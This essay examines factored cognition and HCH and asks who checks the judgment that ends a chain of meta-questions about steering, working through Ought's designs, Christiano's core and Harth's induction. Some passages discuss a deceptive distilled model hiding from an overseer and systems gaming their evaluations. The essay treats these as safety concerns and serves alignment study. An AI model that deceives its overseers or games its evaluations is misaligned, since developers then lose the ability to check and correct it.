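# Unchecked intuition at the end of the regress in factored cognition and HCH

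## What are factored cognition and HCH, and where does the regress begin?

Factored cognition means breaking a thinking task into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone with little context. A participant works on one narrow question for a few minutes and passes the result on, often without knowing what larger problem the question came from. The non-profit Ought made this its main project in 2018. In a progress update that July, Ought (2018) said it aimed to find out whether small pieces of work by "individual agents who don't know the big picture" can add up to answers to difficult questions.

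Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, devised HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which takes factored cognition to its limit. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The approach is of interest for AI because people who write out their thinking in small steps leave a record that others can inspect and that a developer can train a model on.

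Both schemes need someone to steer, which means repeatedly deciding which question to ask next and when to stop asking. Steering is also a thinking task, so a participant can turn it into a question and send it off like any other, which is where the regress begins.

### Ought's workspace

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought set out the design in a talk to several research groups in April and May 2018, and Ought (2018) published the transcript. The basic unit is the workspace. Each workspace is a node in a tree of questions and holds one question and a scratchpad. The person who opens it can reply to the question, write notes on the scratchpad or ask a subquestion. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who can do the same three things. The subquestions make up the decomposition of the original question, though a user normally chooses each one after reading the answer to the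 previous one.

Each participant works only briefly (Stuhlmüller's figure is 15 minutes per workspace), and workspaces communicate only through questions and answers. No participant has time to build up a private understanding of the problem, so whatever the group learns has to be written down.

A budget keeps the tree from growing without limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a March 2018 review of possible designs, describes how it works. A user who asks a subquestion sets a limit on how much of her own budget it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, which she subtracts from her budget. In the taxonomy's example, 351 × 5019, the user might use part of her budget to get 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700 and another part to get 51 × 5019 = 255,969, then add the two herself.

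When an object is too large to paste into a question, a user can send a pointer, which is a reference that the next person can open or pass on unopened. For example, a user who wants to know why the hero of a novel crashed his car can send a pointer to the novel with her question. With pointers and short time limits, much of the work starts to look like running a program. A participant may simply apply instruction #1 to every item of list #2 without reading either one.

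Pausing the clock while a worker waits for an answer would give her extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the time limit. Ought preferred to have one worker act up to the first subquestion and a second take over once the answer arrives. This matters for steering because, even inside a single workspace, the person who picks the third question may never have met the person who picked the first, and knows her reasons only as far as she wrote them down.

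In the talk that Ought published, Stuhlmüller also gives a more exact description using two functions. The human policy, H, takes a context (a frozen snapshot of a workspace) and returns an action, such as asking a particular subquestion. The transition function takes the context and the action and returns new contexts. When the action is asking a subquestion, it returns the old workspace with a reference to the subquestion added and a fresh workspace for the subquestion. A programmer can write the transition function in an afternoon. H covers everything that takes judgment, including the choice of the next question, which the human makes in a few minutes at most.

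### HCH, amplification and distillation

Christiano's definition starts with a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. It therefore imitates a Hugh with a machine that itself imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on. Nobody can build such a machine, but Christiano offered it in 2016 as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. In the notation of Ought's taxonomy, f(x, n) is the solution that a procedure produces for task x with at most n calls to a human worker, and HCH is the limiting case of recursive calls with no bound on n.

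In weak HCH, a copy of Hugh answers one question and is then discarded. In strong HCH, Hugh can ask the same copy follow-up questions, and his messages can contain pointers to other copies.

If Hugh forwarded each question to the machine unchanged, there would be an endless chain of Hughs, none of whom did any work. The recursion produces an answer only if the questions get easier along the way and some Hugh eventually answers one without using the machine.

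Amplification and distillation are meant to make something like HCH practical to run on real machines. Amplification lets an agent, at first a person, call copies of itself, so that together they can answer questions that one alone could not. Each repetition adds a level to the tree, which has on the order of 2ⁿ nodes after n steps, or about a million after twenty. Distillation avoids the need to run such a large tree. Developers train a fast model to answer as the small tree does, then build the next small tree out of copies of that model. The second tree may have only three nodes, but each of its advisers is ideally as capable as the whole first tree.

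In the talk published by Ought, Stuhlmüller said that faithful distillation in rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed in May 2018. In notes he added later, he said he would now describe the training more as reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) than as imitation. He also pointed out that the resulting network copies only the tree's inputs and outputs, not the steps in between.

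### A present for a friend

Steering can itself become a question, as an invented example shows. Ana opens a workspace that contains the question "What should I give my friend Mara for her birthday?" and a budget for a few dozen subquestions. She could start by asking what Mara does in her free time, what Mara has complained about lately, or what Mara's other friends are giving. She has no strong view about which is best, and a poor start would waste budget, so she writes down all three options and sends off the question "What should I ask first?" This is a meta-question, a question about how to tackle another question.

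It goes to Ben, who has never heard of Mara. He can see a case for each of the three candidates but no obvious way to rank them. He asks, "How should I decide what to ask first when the problem is choosing a present?"

Chloe gets that question. She could pass on another, "How should I choose between rules for picking a first question?", and somebody would open a workspace to answer it. Instead, it strikes her that the best first question is the one whose answer rules out the most shops, and she sends that back as her reply. She might come up with a reason if someone pressed her, but nobody does, and no workspace contains a reason.

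Once Ben has Chloe's rule, he applies it to Ana's list, decides that hobbies rule out the most shops, and tells Ana. Ana then asks what Mara does in her free time and attaches a pointer to a year of messages. A fourth participant, Dev, opens the pointer, reads the messages, and reports that Mara has taken up baking bread. After a few more subquestions, Ana settles on a proving basket.

Someone who reads the tree afterwards can follow most of this. Ana opened with hobbies because Ben recommended it, and Ben recommended it because of Chloe's rule. But the reader finds no reason for Chloe's rule. If she had thought, just as quickly, that a first question should turn up something Mara needs and hasn't bought, Ben would probably have sent Ana to the complaints, Dev would have read the same messages with another question in mind, and Mara might have got a pair of warm gloves.

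(Ana's three candidates also just occurred to her, as did her decision to ask for help with the first question and not with, say, the price. Unexplained steps turn up all over a tree like this one. Chloe's is the one at which the chain of questions about steering ran out.)

### Going meta, and why users have to

Ana's detour follows a general pattern that Stuhlmüller recommends. In the talk that Ought published, a user who faces problem #1 first asks, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and gets back an answer, #2. The user then asks for the result of executing approach #2 on problem #1. Since #1 and #2 can be pointers, she can pass a plan from the people who devised it to the people who will execute it without reading it herself. The people in a subtree with its own budget now choose the approach instead of her, and a bigger budget there can change the whole approach.

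One can also "go meta twice", as Stuhlmüller puts it, and ask how to approach the problem of finding an approach, as Ben did with Chloe. Stuhlmüller gives no rule for how many times to go meta.

Stuhlmüller thinks that users cannot avoid the move if the system is to produce very good solutions to hard problems, perhaps as good as those of any other systematic method. Most of the examples in his talk are easier, such as multiplication, adding up a list, and roughly estimating a quantity from upper and lower bounds on its components. In each of these, the person at the top already knows a sensible way to split the task, but she doesn't know one for a problem far beyond her own abilities. The difficulty is in finding the decomposition, not in a lack of computing power. He notes that people following this procedure can carry out any algorithm, so if they fail at a problem, it is because they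 could not come up with the right program by putting short tasks together.

Stuhlmüller gives an example from language. A fluent speaker can tell at a glance whether one sentence contradicts another, but that skill doesn't help with a language that none of the participants knows. They would have to work out the meaning of a sentence explicitly from the meanings of its parts, and Stuhlmüller thinks getting that decomposition right is "substantially harder" than the original task. A user is unlikely to find it by taking the first decomposition that comes to mind, so she will need the system's help to reason about which decompositions would work and how to look for them. In his later notes he conceded "a bit of a sleight of hand" in having shown mostly the easy kind of decomposition, when in the long run participants would be specifying general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts.

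The argument applies to problems that no single participant knows how to begin, which are exactly the problems people would want such a system for. Someone choosing a birthday present or multiplying two numbers loses little by skipping meta-questions.

Ought soon ran into the same problem in practice. An app for factored cognition has to decide which workspace to show to which participant next. In its December progress update, Ought (2018) thought it most natural in the long run to leave this to the system itself, by asking questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" It called such meta-reasoning critical to "the promise and challenge of factored cognition". In the meantime Ought used an automatic scheduler, because human managers had found the job harder than expected. One might want to keep some such program even in the long run, because the question about user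 #312 needs a workspace too, and something has to choose the participant who will see it.

### Where the questions run out

The most thorough attempt to put steering inside the tree is meta-execution, a design described in Ought's taxonomy. Normally, a person looks at a context and picks an action. In meta-execution, the context goes behind a pointer, and a second tree of people works out what action to take. Each choice in the first tree, including what to ask next, is therefore made by its own tree.

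This helps in some ways, because people can analyse a context piece by piece when seeing all of it at once might have led them astray. But the people in the second tree also have to choose their actions, and they do so in the ordinary way. The taxonomy says that the mechanism "still bottoms out at H", and it says of H that "her brain is a black box to us". One could add a third tree to make the second tree's choices, but its members would then have to choose their own actions in the ordinary way.

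More budget doesn't remove the problem either. This argument is a reconstruction from the definitions, not one that Stuhlmüller makes in his talk. With a finite budget, each meta-question gets only a share of what is left, so after some number of levels a participant has too little to ask another question and must answer on her own. HCH has no budget limit, but a Hugh who met every question with a further question about how to approach it would never reply, and every Hugh waiting on him would wait forever. Any tree that delivers an answer therefore contains at least one participant who decided what to do without first asking how to decide.

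In this example, Chloe ended the series of meta-questions. A default rule that the designers wrote beforehand could also have ended it, as could a trained model's tendency to prefer some next steps over others. In each case, the worry is that the series ends in a judgment that nobody in the tree examined.

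## What transparency do these schemes promise?

An unexamined judgment at the end of the meta-questions breaks a promise only if someone promised there would be none. Proponents of these schemes have made four claims about what visible reasoning achieves. Ought claimed that no hidden state builds up while the tree runs, and that any bad outcome has to pass through steps that humans endorsed. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, argued by induction that the answers are correct if each person draws the correct conclusion from correct sub-answers. Finally, anyone who wants to replace the tree with a fast model has to claim that the model behaves as the tree would.

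### No hidden state builds up

Someone who spends a month on a problem ends up with opinions she can't fully account for. In Stuhlmüller's example, fact-checking, people who weigh the evidence for a politician's statement seem to adjust "opaque internal models" a little at a time, using rules of thumb they find hard to put into words. Ought tried to prevent this by giving each workspace to a different person for a short time. Stuhlmüller says this guarantees that there is "no unobserved latent state that is accumulated over time", where latent state means whatever a participant has in mind but hasn't written down.

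The guarantee covers only what passes from one workspace to the next, not what a participant thinks during her fifteen minutes. A reader with a full transcript could see everything each participant had in front of her and which question she asked next, but not which questions she considered and dropped, or why, unless she wrote that down. Ana's other two openings are on record only because she asked for help choosing between them.

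The gap exists partly because the record is meant to serve as training data. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's overview page, the only concrete way to turn deliberation into training data is to record how people deliberate "using explicit actions in narrow contexts". Training a model by imitation requires a record of what the person saw and what she did next, but not of her reasons.

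### Bad outcomes pass through endorsed steps

Developers usually train AI systems on results, so they can't observe how a system reaches its decisions. Stuhlmüller proposed training on the reasoning itself, using steps that people consider good. A harmful result would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He calls this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, though a much better starting point than training on results alone.

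In a weak sense, a person endorses a step just by taking it. Stuhlmüller's stated objective is stronger, since he wants the system to choose the actions that people would endorse after deliberation. A transcript is enough to establish weak endorsement, because it contains the steps people took, but somebody would have to go back and deliberate about those steps to establish the stronger kind.

Ought later made a more ambitious version of the claim. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process, and describes the second as "safety by construction". The idea is that people understand the role of every component and build each one on the strength of arguments that it will do its job. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this way before they had seen it work, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. (*Thoughts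 on process based supervision* notes in an update from January 2025 that the idea now also goes by the name MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".)

In one of Ought's examples, a person wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks that each study has subjects who resemble her, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. A reader of her transcript could follow every exclusion, but could not tell whether she had thought of asking about dose and decided not to.

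Ought says that the system can split up tasks for itself, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". Safety by construction therefore requires an argument for the choice of split too. Ought hedges its promise of transparency. It says that understanding the components "may" let developers avoid systems that game their evaluations, and it hopes to limit black-box computation but doesn't suggest that all of it will be eliminated.

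### The answers are right by induction

Harth thinks the purpose of factored cognition is outer alignment, and that people misread it when they take it as a way to make AI more capable. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains outer alignment by asking whether developers would like a model that really was trying to achieve the objective they trained it on. Outer alignment is hard to achieve because a human can't easily judge the work of a system more capable than she is. Factored cognition is supposed to reduce the judging to tasks small enough for her to manage.

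In Harth's *A guide to iterated amplification and debate*, Hannah plays the part of Hugh, and each model Aₖ learns to imitate Hannah when she has access to the previous model, Aₖ₋₁. Hannah answers the easiest questions correctly on her own. If Aₖ₋₁ is correct on questions up to some level of difficulty, Hannah can split a slightly harder question into ones that Aₖ₋₁ can handle and work out the right answer from its replies. By induction, the developers are training on correct answers at every level.

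According to Harth, Hannah can make a mistake only in her last step, when she judges that the replies imply the answer. Finding a good split is a separate problem. The guide concedes that a suitable split might exist and Hannah might not be clever enough to find it. It gives this as a reason for using debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges one small disputed claim. The human in debate never has to find a split and at most has to check one.

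The induction also needs a base case. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the reader cousin_it pointed out that more than one pattern of answers might fit Christiano's definition. For example, the machine could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy of Hugh would then be doing what Hugh would do with that machine. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't determine a single system if the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad systems.

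Christiano's claim for HCH in that post is more modest than Harth's induction. He was unsure whether a practical version would keep reflecting the human's judgment, because a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable. Hubinger says the outer alignment of this kind of training depends on whether HCH is aligned, which depends heavily on the people in the tree and the policy they follow, including how they choose their questions.

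A full transcript is most useful for checking whether the reply in any workspace follows from its sub-answers. A reader can't tell from it whether other questions would have changed the reply.

### The distilled model behaves as the tree would

Everything so far concerns a tree of people, but the product would be a trained model. The guide says that the model behaves like the tree only "insofar as the imitation step 'works'". Hubinger calls this problem inner alignment, the question of whether the trained model is actually trying to do what its developers trained it to do.

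A transcript helps little with this because nobody runs the large tree, so there is no record of the steps that the model stands in for. Stuhlmüller's later notes treat checking the distilled model as a separate task, which developers might do with tools that inspect the inside of neural networks.

In one proposal that Hubinger examines, a human with access to the previous version of the model inspects each new version for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, using such tools and deliberately difficult inputs. The overseer is always at least as strong as the system the new model is learning to imitate. But the new model may still end up stronger than that system, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and a deceptive model might be able to hide even from an overseer stronger than itself. Hubinger suggests that it may be easier to check a simpler property that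 would rule out deception, which is that the model picks its outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores their consequences.

Developers could instead include acceptable behaviour in the training objective. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that this gives only a weak guarantee, which holds on average and only for the kinds of input used in training.

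### Seeing, endorsing and verifying

These claims are easy to confuse because "we can check every step" might mean that we can see, endorse or verify each one. A reader sees a step if it is in the record. Someone endorses a step if she judges it reasonable, and verifies it if she establishes that it does what it is supposed to do, on grounds other than its seeming reasonable. This distinction is a reconstruction, but the claims depend on it. Ought's guarantee about hidden state is about seeing steps, and Harth's induction needs each person to verify that her sub-answers support her reply.

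WebGPT, a question-answering system that Ought mentions, illustrates how a step can be visible without anyone having endorsed it. According to Ought, the system learned whatever query strategies led to highly rated final answers, rather than learning to imitate people's queries. An observer can read each query, but no person ever judged it to be a sensible search.

By contrast, when a user computes 351 × 5019 by splitting 351 into 300 and 51, anyone can easily check that the two smaller products make up the original one and that she added them correctly. They don't need to know why she chose that split over 350 and 1.

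A choice of question is harder to verify than a sum because a question isn't true or false. The transcript covers only the tree that ran, so to verify that hobbies were the best place for Ana to start, a reader would have to compare that choice with the alternatives, perhaps by running the tree again from each one.

### Do understandable parts make an understandable whole?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people might not understand a system even if every step were visible and somebody had endorsed each one. He understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler, and how to program and train a neural network. He also knows how these pieces fit together, but he doesn't know what goes on inside a trained network. So a system built from interpretable pieces isn't necessarily interpretable. Likewise, someone could watch every logic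 gate in a computer and find nothing suspicious at any of them, and this would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program from running.

Wentworth applies the argument to HCH. If the members of a group were capable enough to predict what the whole group would do, each could act to keep it on course. But people usually can't make such predictions in a large organisation, where much of what matters never gets recorded in the managers' spreadsheets. He adds that splitting the work more finely makes things worse, because more then depends on how the pieces combine.

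Ivan Vendrov replied that supporters of factored cognition can accept this. He argued that interpretable parts don't necessarily make an interpretable whole, but designers can choose to combine them so that they do. His examples are semiconductor factories, military operations involving millions of soldiers, and the Linux kernel, with its tens of millions of lines of code. Vendrov agrees that combining the parts is the central problem, but sees it as more of an engineering problem than a research problem. He worries more that equally powerful but uninterpretable systems might be much easier to build. Another commenter doubted that anyone understands even his examples well enough, given how often such things go wrong.

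*Search versus design* gives Vendrov some support. It argues that people who design something arrange it into subsystems and pair each with a helpful story about what it does. Machine learning finds its products by search, and they are harder to understand. This difference helps explain why Wentworth and Vendrov choose such different examples. Wentworth's network acquired its internal organisation through training, whereas people divided up the kernel and could explain the divisions to one another.

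A tree of questions could turn out either way. People choose how to divide the work, but they do so as they go, a few minutes at a time, and perhaps none of them ever sees the whole tree. Vendrov's reply works for such a tree to the extent that the people who choose the questions explain how the pieces fit together.

### Which promises does Chloe's rule threaten?

Chloe's rule for ruling out shops doesn't violate Ought's guarantee against hidden state, because she brought no private notes from earlier in the problem and everything she passed on is in her reply.

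She also endorsed the rule in the weak sense, by sending it. Nobody deliberated about it, so we don't know whether people would endorse it after deliberation. They could deliberate now, but they would need to decide how, and that inquiry would have its own stopping point. Stuhlmüller made a similar observation about the "weird loop" in an objective partly defined by the deliberation it is meant to improve. Safety by construction suffers most, because it requires an argument that each component will do its job well, and there is no such argument for the component that sent Ana towards hobbies.

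Harth's induction is safe wherever people can tell whether their answers are enough to settle the question. The user who multiplies 351 by 5019 can tell, but Ana has no comparable test for a birthday present and would probably have been just as content with the gloves. For questions like hers, the final check relies partly on the assumption that somebody asked the right things.

Whether distillation succeeds doesn't depend on what Chloe did. If it succeeds, the model will reproduce her preference for questions that rule out shops, and readers will no longer have a workspace where they could notice that she never gave a reason.

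## What ends the regress, and how does it differ from any other unexplained step?

An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, lists as one advantage of factored cognition that people can also split up the task of splitting. But eventually some judgment has to be made without being split up further, whether it is a hunch like Chloe's, a rule the designers wrote beforehand or a habit of a trained model. Any of these might have led Ana to the same first question, but an overseer would not have the same chances to examine each of them.

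### A rule written beforehand

If the designers' manual had said, "When choosing a first question, pick the one whose answer rules out the most options," Ben would have applied this rule to Ana's list, and Chloe would never have opened a workspace. Ana would have received the same advice, but the judgment behind it would have been written in the manual, where anyone could have spent weeks disputing it before the tree ran.

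*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used rules of this sort when it tested amplification and distillation on five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program chose every subquestion in place of the human. In one task, the model is given a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and has to say where an element x ends up after k applications of σ. The program always halves the problem, using the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and adds a single step when the number is odd. To follow x through sixteen steps, it asks where x is after eight and then where that element goes in another eight. A sceptic can prove before training starts that this split works for every permutation.

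The program's rule for finding the shortest path between two points in a network involves more discretion. The program asks for the first point along the path, then compares the reply with an alternative, which it gets by either asking the same question again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. It keeps whichever is closer. Presumably the random pick helps the search escape a poor early answer. Other designers might have chosen the alternative differently, but everyone can see what these designers did. The rule also covers some of the cases in which it doesn't work. If the point that comes back isn't a neighbour of the starting point, the program returns a question mark instead of a distance.

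A limit on effort is also a default rule. Christiano and colleagues describe a training procedure that fixes the number of subquestions per question in advance, so nobody decides during a run that the answers so far are enough. One design in Ought's taxonomy is a relay, in which each worker gets the problem, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of calls remaining. With three calls, the third worker sees that none remain and has to reply. The limit determines when the series ends but not what she should say, so she falls back on a hunch or some other rule. The limit is also the same whether her question is trivial or the one everything depends on.

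Written rules fail in cases that their writers didn't foresee. If Mara had just lost everything she owned in a fire, Ana would still follow the manual and ask about hobbies, and nobody in the tree would have the job of objecting. An investigator could at least find the sentence in the manual that caused the mistake and rewrite it.

### A habit learned from examples

The hand-written program was a stand-in for part of the full method that Christiano and colleagues propose, in which a person, H, chooses the subquestions at first and a model, H′, learns to choose as she does. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁, and a second model, X, replies with A₁. After k rounds, H writes her answer A, and the developers store the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). H′ learns from these transcripts to predict H's next subquestion or final answer. H′ then takes her place and answers many more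 questions with X's help, while X learns to give the resulting answers in a single step.

H′ needs relatively few examples because it learns only how to ask subquestions and combine their answers. In the experiments, the hand-written program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas a model that learned the same tasks from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The method is meant to use few examples, but this also means that a quirk in a few thousand of them can affect every answer H′ later helps produce.

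Amplification has no external objective that would correct such a quirk. The paper compares the method with Expert Iteration, the family of techniques behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a search algorithm looks ahead for better moves and a network learns to imitate it, much as X imitates the person and her assistants. A program that habitually considers the wrong moves loses games, so training tends to remove the habit. In amplification, according to Christiano and colleagues, the idea of a good answer is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies of X, and the method has no other measure of it. H′ succeeds to the extent that it predicts H, so if H asks about hobbies, H′ learns to do the same, whether H asked on a whim or had proved that hobbies came first.

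The paper adds that once X is very sophisticated, people might delegate even "identify a useful subquestion" to it. X itself would then answer the meta-question. The regress then runs back through the training history instead of up the tree (this is a reconstruction from the training procedure). X knows how to suggest a subquestion because earlier in training H′ coordinated weaker copies of X to come up with one. What H′ asked then derives from choices that H once made. The regress ends with H's decision in an old transcript, plus whatever the network does to fill the gaps between examples.

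Overseers can read the transcripts before training and test the models on new cases afterwards, but they can't read how H′ gets from the transcripts to its answers on those cases. They have even less to read for X, which learns only the answers. Christiano and colleagues note that X may handle the problem whole, in a way that resembles none of H's steps.

Language models have made it easy to skip H's transcripts almost entirely. In the method that *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* calls factored decomposition, the developers give a language model instructions and a few worked examples. The model then generates the subquestions and answers each one in a new context. The people who wrote the examples can defend them. But a few examples leave many cases uncovered, and in those cases the model's choice of subquestion depends on what it learned in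 earlier training.

A learned prior tends to fail in the same way everywhere. If one model guides the decomposition at every node, a question it habitually overlooks goes unasked throughout the tree. The 2018 experiments don't show how serious this is. Christiano and colleagues say their results leave open whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, and whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

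### A person's hunch

Chloe couldn't have said where her rule came from. She may have learned it by once wasting an afternoon in the wrong shops. Only she could have examined it, during her few minutes in the workspace, and nothing prompted her to.

Someone could ask her about it later, but her explanation might be new thinking rather than a report of the old. Harth gives a mathematical example in *Intuition*, one of his posts on factored cognition. You see a conjecture and immediately feel that it is true. When asked why, you find a short proof after two minutes. The proof may be good, but it can't be what made you believe the conjecture, because you already believed it.

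An investigator could also put similar questions to Chloe and see what she recommends, as developers do with a model. Unlike a model with fixed weights, though, Chloe changes with fatigue, mood and whatever she read that morning. When a tree consists of many different people, their lapses are at least uneven, and some will notice what others miss. (HCH loses this benefit, because Hugh sits at every node and takes his blind spots with him.)

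A hunch is most useful because it can respond to the case at hand. If Chloe had heard about the fire, she would probably have ignored hobbies and told Ben to find out what Mara needed. But the question she received included neither the fire nor Mara. Ana's question was about a particular friend, Ben's was about presents in general, and a further question from Chloe would have been about choosing between rules. When meta-questions lose detail in this way, the last person in the series may know too little for her hunch to be any better than the manual.

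### Could a small core do all the steering?

Having fewer final judgments is one way to make them easier to oversee. Christiano has asked whether a small "core" of reasoning, a limited set of simple questions whose answers are used repeatedly, could support thinking of any sophistication.

Christiano came to this by considering skills that people can't break into steps. Someone who has learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence only by looking at it and letting the translation come. Christiano proposes to split such tasks up anyway, so that no translator sees the whole sentence, and to accept a worse translation. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to say only that one should consult a dictionary. He calls the person at the bottom an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He accepts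 this limit for the sake of security, because a short and common query is less likely to contain something that would corrupt her.

Christiano defines "common" by imagining that he picks queries at random. He uses a mixture of methods, and half of the time he picks a random query and then a random subquery that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that he picks Q, then the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so common queries count as simple. The query "When did [a] happen?" comes up both when someone wonders whether a caused the Great Depression and when someone wonders whether a was a consequence of the Spanish flu, so it can be more common, and therefore simpler, than either of those queries. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one.

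The hope is that the impoverished overseer is still universal, which here means that enough copies of her, working together, could become arbitrarily smart. But they couldn't do everything a person can, because some problems need knowledge the overseer lacks. They would have to get that knowledge from outside, for instance from human translators, and learn how far to trust it.

William Saunders explains what this would mean in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, where he calls such a person a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer takes in as much of her task as she can read in the time allowed, between 15 minutes and a day, while a low-bandwidth overseer handles only inputs from a finite set. Christiano feels fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, which Saunders translates into roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, respectively.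 Because the set is finite, one could record in advance what the human does with every input and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do some task should also doubt that an amplified low-bandwidth overseer could.

Chloe's hunch would survive this treatment. Ben's question to her has fifteen words, so it might well be short enough for the table, and the entry beside it would be her rule about ruling out shops. Her passing thought would become written advice that stays the same every time, and an auditor could look it up before anyone relied on it. Christiano estimates that a person who handles one query every 30 seconds can handle about 200,000 in a working year, so 500 auditors could read a table of 10⁸ entries in a year.

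Christiano thinks it quite uncertain, though, whether anyone who read the entries would understand why they work together. Around 2018, he estimated that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that we understand or a messy core learned from humans. He expects that even an explicit core would capture how people go about answering questions such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than the answers themselves. If so, much of the core would be guidance on what to ask and in what order, and the question of who checks that guidance would largely be a question about who checks the core.

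An explicit core would be a default rule that comes with reasons, so auditors would have an argument to check. They could ask why a first question should rule out as many options as possible, find a premise they reject, and work out what the rule implies for situations nobody has met yet. Christiano expects that such a core would make it much easier to analyze amplification and verify its results.

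A messy core would be closer to a learned prior, or to a huge collection of hunches that somebody wrote down. An auditor could find Chloe's entry and still not know whether it mattered, whether its opposite would have served as well, or which other entries depended on it. She could change it and run the system again, but that would tell her about the cases she ran and might tell her nothing about the others. (One could also try to write a messy core's preferences down in words, which amounts to turning it into an explicit one after the fact.)

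Low-bandwidth oversight also differs in timing. Saunders points out that it requires people to solve a set of hard problems beforehand, including how to decompose tasks at all and how to approach philosophical questions explicitly. A capable high-bandwidth overseer could partly deal with these as they came up, perhaps making good enough decisions without an explicit theory of decision-making, but she would be relying on the kind of judgment that a core is supposed to replace. Saunders says that his usual picture of an AI that learns to reason from humans doesn't fit the low-bandwidth version, in which humans first figure out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that.

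Even with an explicit core, somebody still has to decide that the core is good enough. Christiano discusses this problem in *Towards formalizing universality*. A person whose inputs are limited lacks some of our know-how, so we would have to judge her system from a similarly limited point of view, and then ask how we know that this point of view is adequate. He sees a danger of begging the question, and calls the matter "probably OK" but subtle. The judgment that a core is adequate at least concerns a fixed document, which many people can examine for as long as they like, whereas Chloe had a few minutes.

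### Isn't every step like this?

The complaint against Chloe so far has been that she couldn't explain herself and nobody examined what she did, but the same might be said of every step in any tree. This objection can be based on Harth's work, although he uses the same material to question how capable HCH could be, not to defend it.

Harth points out that both HCH and debate contain a step that by definition can't be decomposed. In HCH, someone has to solve a problem given the answers her subtrees return. In debate, the judge has to assess the last statement, which can't be split further because a debater who could have split it would already have done so. Both steps take place inside one person's head.

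*Intuition* argues that what happens at the end of the regress is always hidden. Harth says we know most things without conscious reasoning, although people usually think of this as special to intuition. You catch a ball without being aware of calculating where it will land, and 40 simply appears when you read 5 × 8, yet hardly anyone would call either of these intuition. He suggests that we speak of intuition when we can't explain a result that seems to need explaining. Catching a ball doesn't seem impressive enough to need an explanation, and we could explain 5 × 8 through addition. In his view, there is only one mode of thinking, and we can explain only some of its results afterwards.

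He calls the hidden operations primitives, a term he takes from another writer on the forum where he published. A primitive is a mental operation whose result a person is aware of but whose workings she can't inspect. Primitives vary from person to person. A computer scientist may know at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else doubles repeatedly from two and may have to break the last step, 512 + 512, into smaller sums. A chess professional has primitives for judging how promising a position looks.

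Choosing a subquestion also relies on primitives. Harth wrote down his thoughts as he multiplied 12 × 17 in his head. He had no primitive that returned the answer, but he had one that took in the exercise and returned a different exercise, 10 × 17, which he could solve at once. He couldn't see how he picked that exercise or how he got 170.

Someone might therefore object that the worry about stopping points applies too widely. If Chloe's rule is suspect because its origins are hidden, then so is 170 + 34 = 204, and so is every inference in any oversight scheme that includes a human. Since none of these would meet the standard, it gives no reason to single out steering.

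This is right as far as it goes. No judgment is transparent all the way down, so nobody can reasonably demand that the last steering judgment be. But we trust our answer to 170 + 34 because we can count it out, use a calculator or ask someone else, not because we can watch the brain add. If a steering hunch is special, the difference must lie in what other people can do with the result.

### Ramanujan and the house numbers

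The most famous example of an unexplained step in this debate is how the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found answers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised it as a hard case for factored cognition in a podcast interview that Harth quotes. Someone gives Ramanujan a difficult problem, he asks himself what sort of thing the answer must be, and the answer comes to him. That doesn't sound like a process one could break into parts.

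The problem in the story is about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to the right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

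Anyone can check this without knowing how he did it. The condition on the house numbers simplifies to 2x² = n(n + 1), where x is the number of the house and n is how many houses the street has. With p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x, it becomes p² − 2q² = 1, a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The solution in the right range is p = 577 and q = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. The house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

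Alex Zhu used Ramanujan to put a question to Christiano's programme in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The title refers to a notion from *Towards formalizing universality*, where Christiano tries to say when one set of beliefs captures everything useful in another. Take an evaluator whose own expectations are 𝔼, and two sets of beliefs, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². The first dominates the second in the evaluator's eyes if

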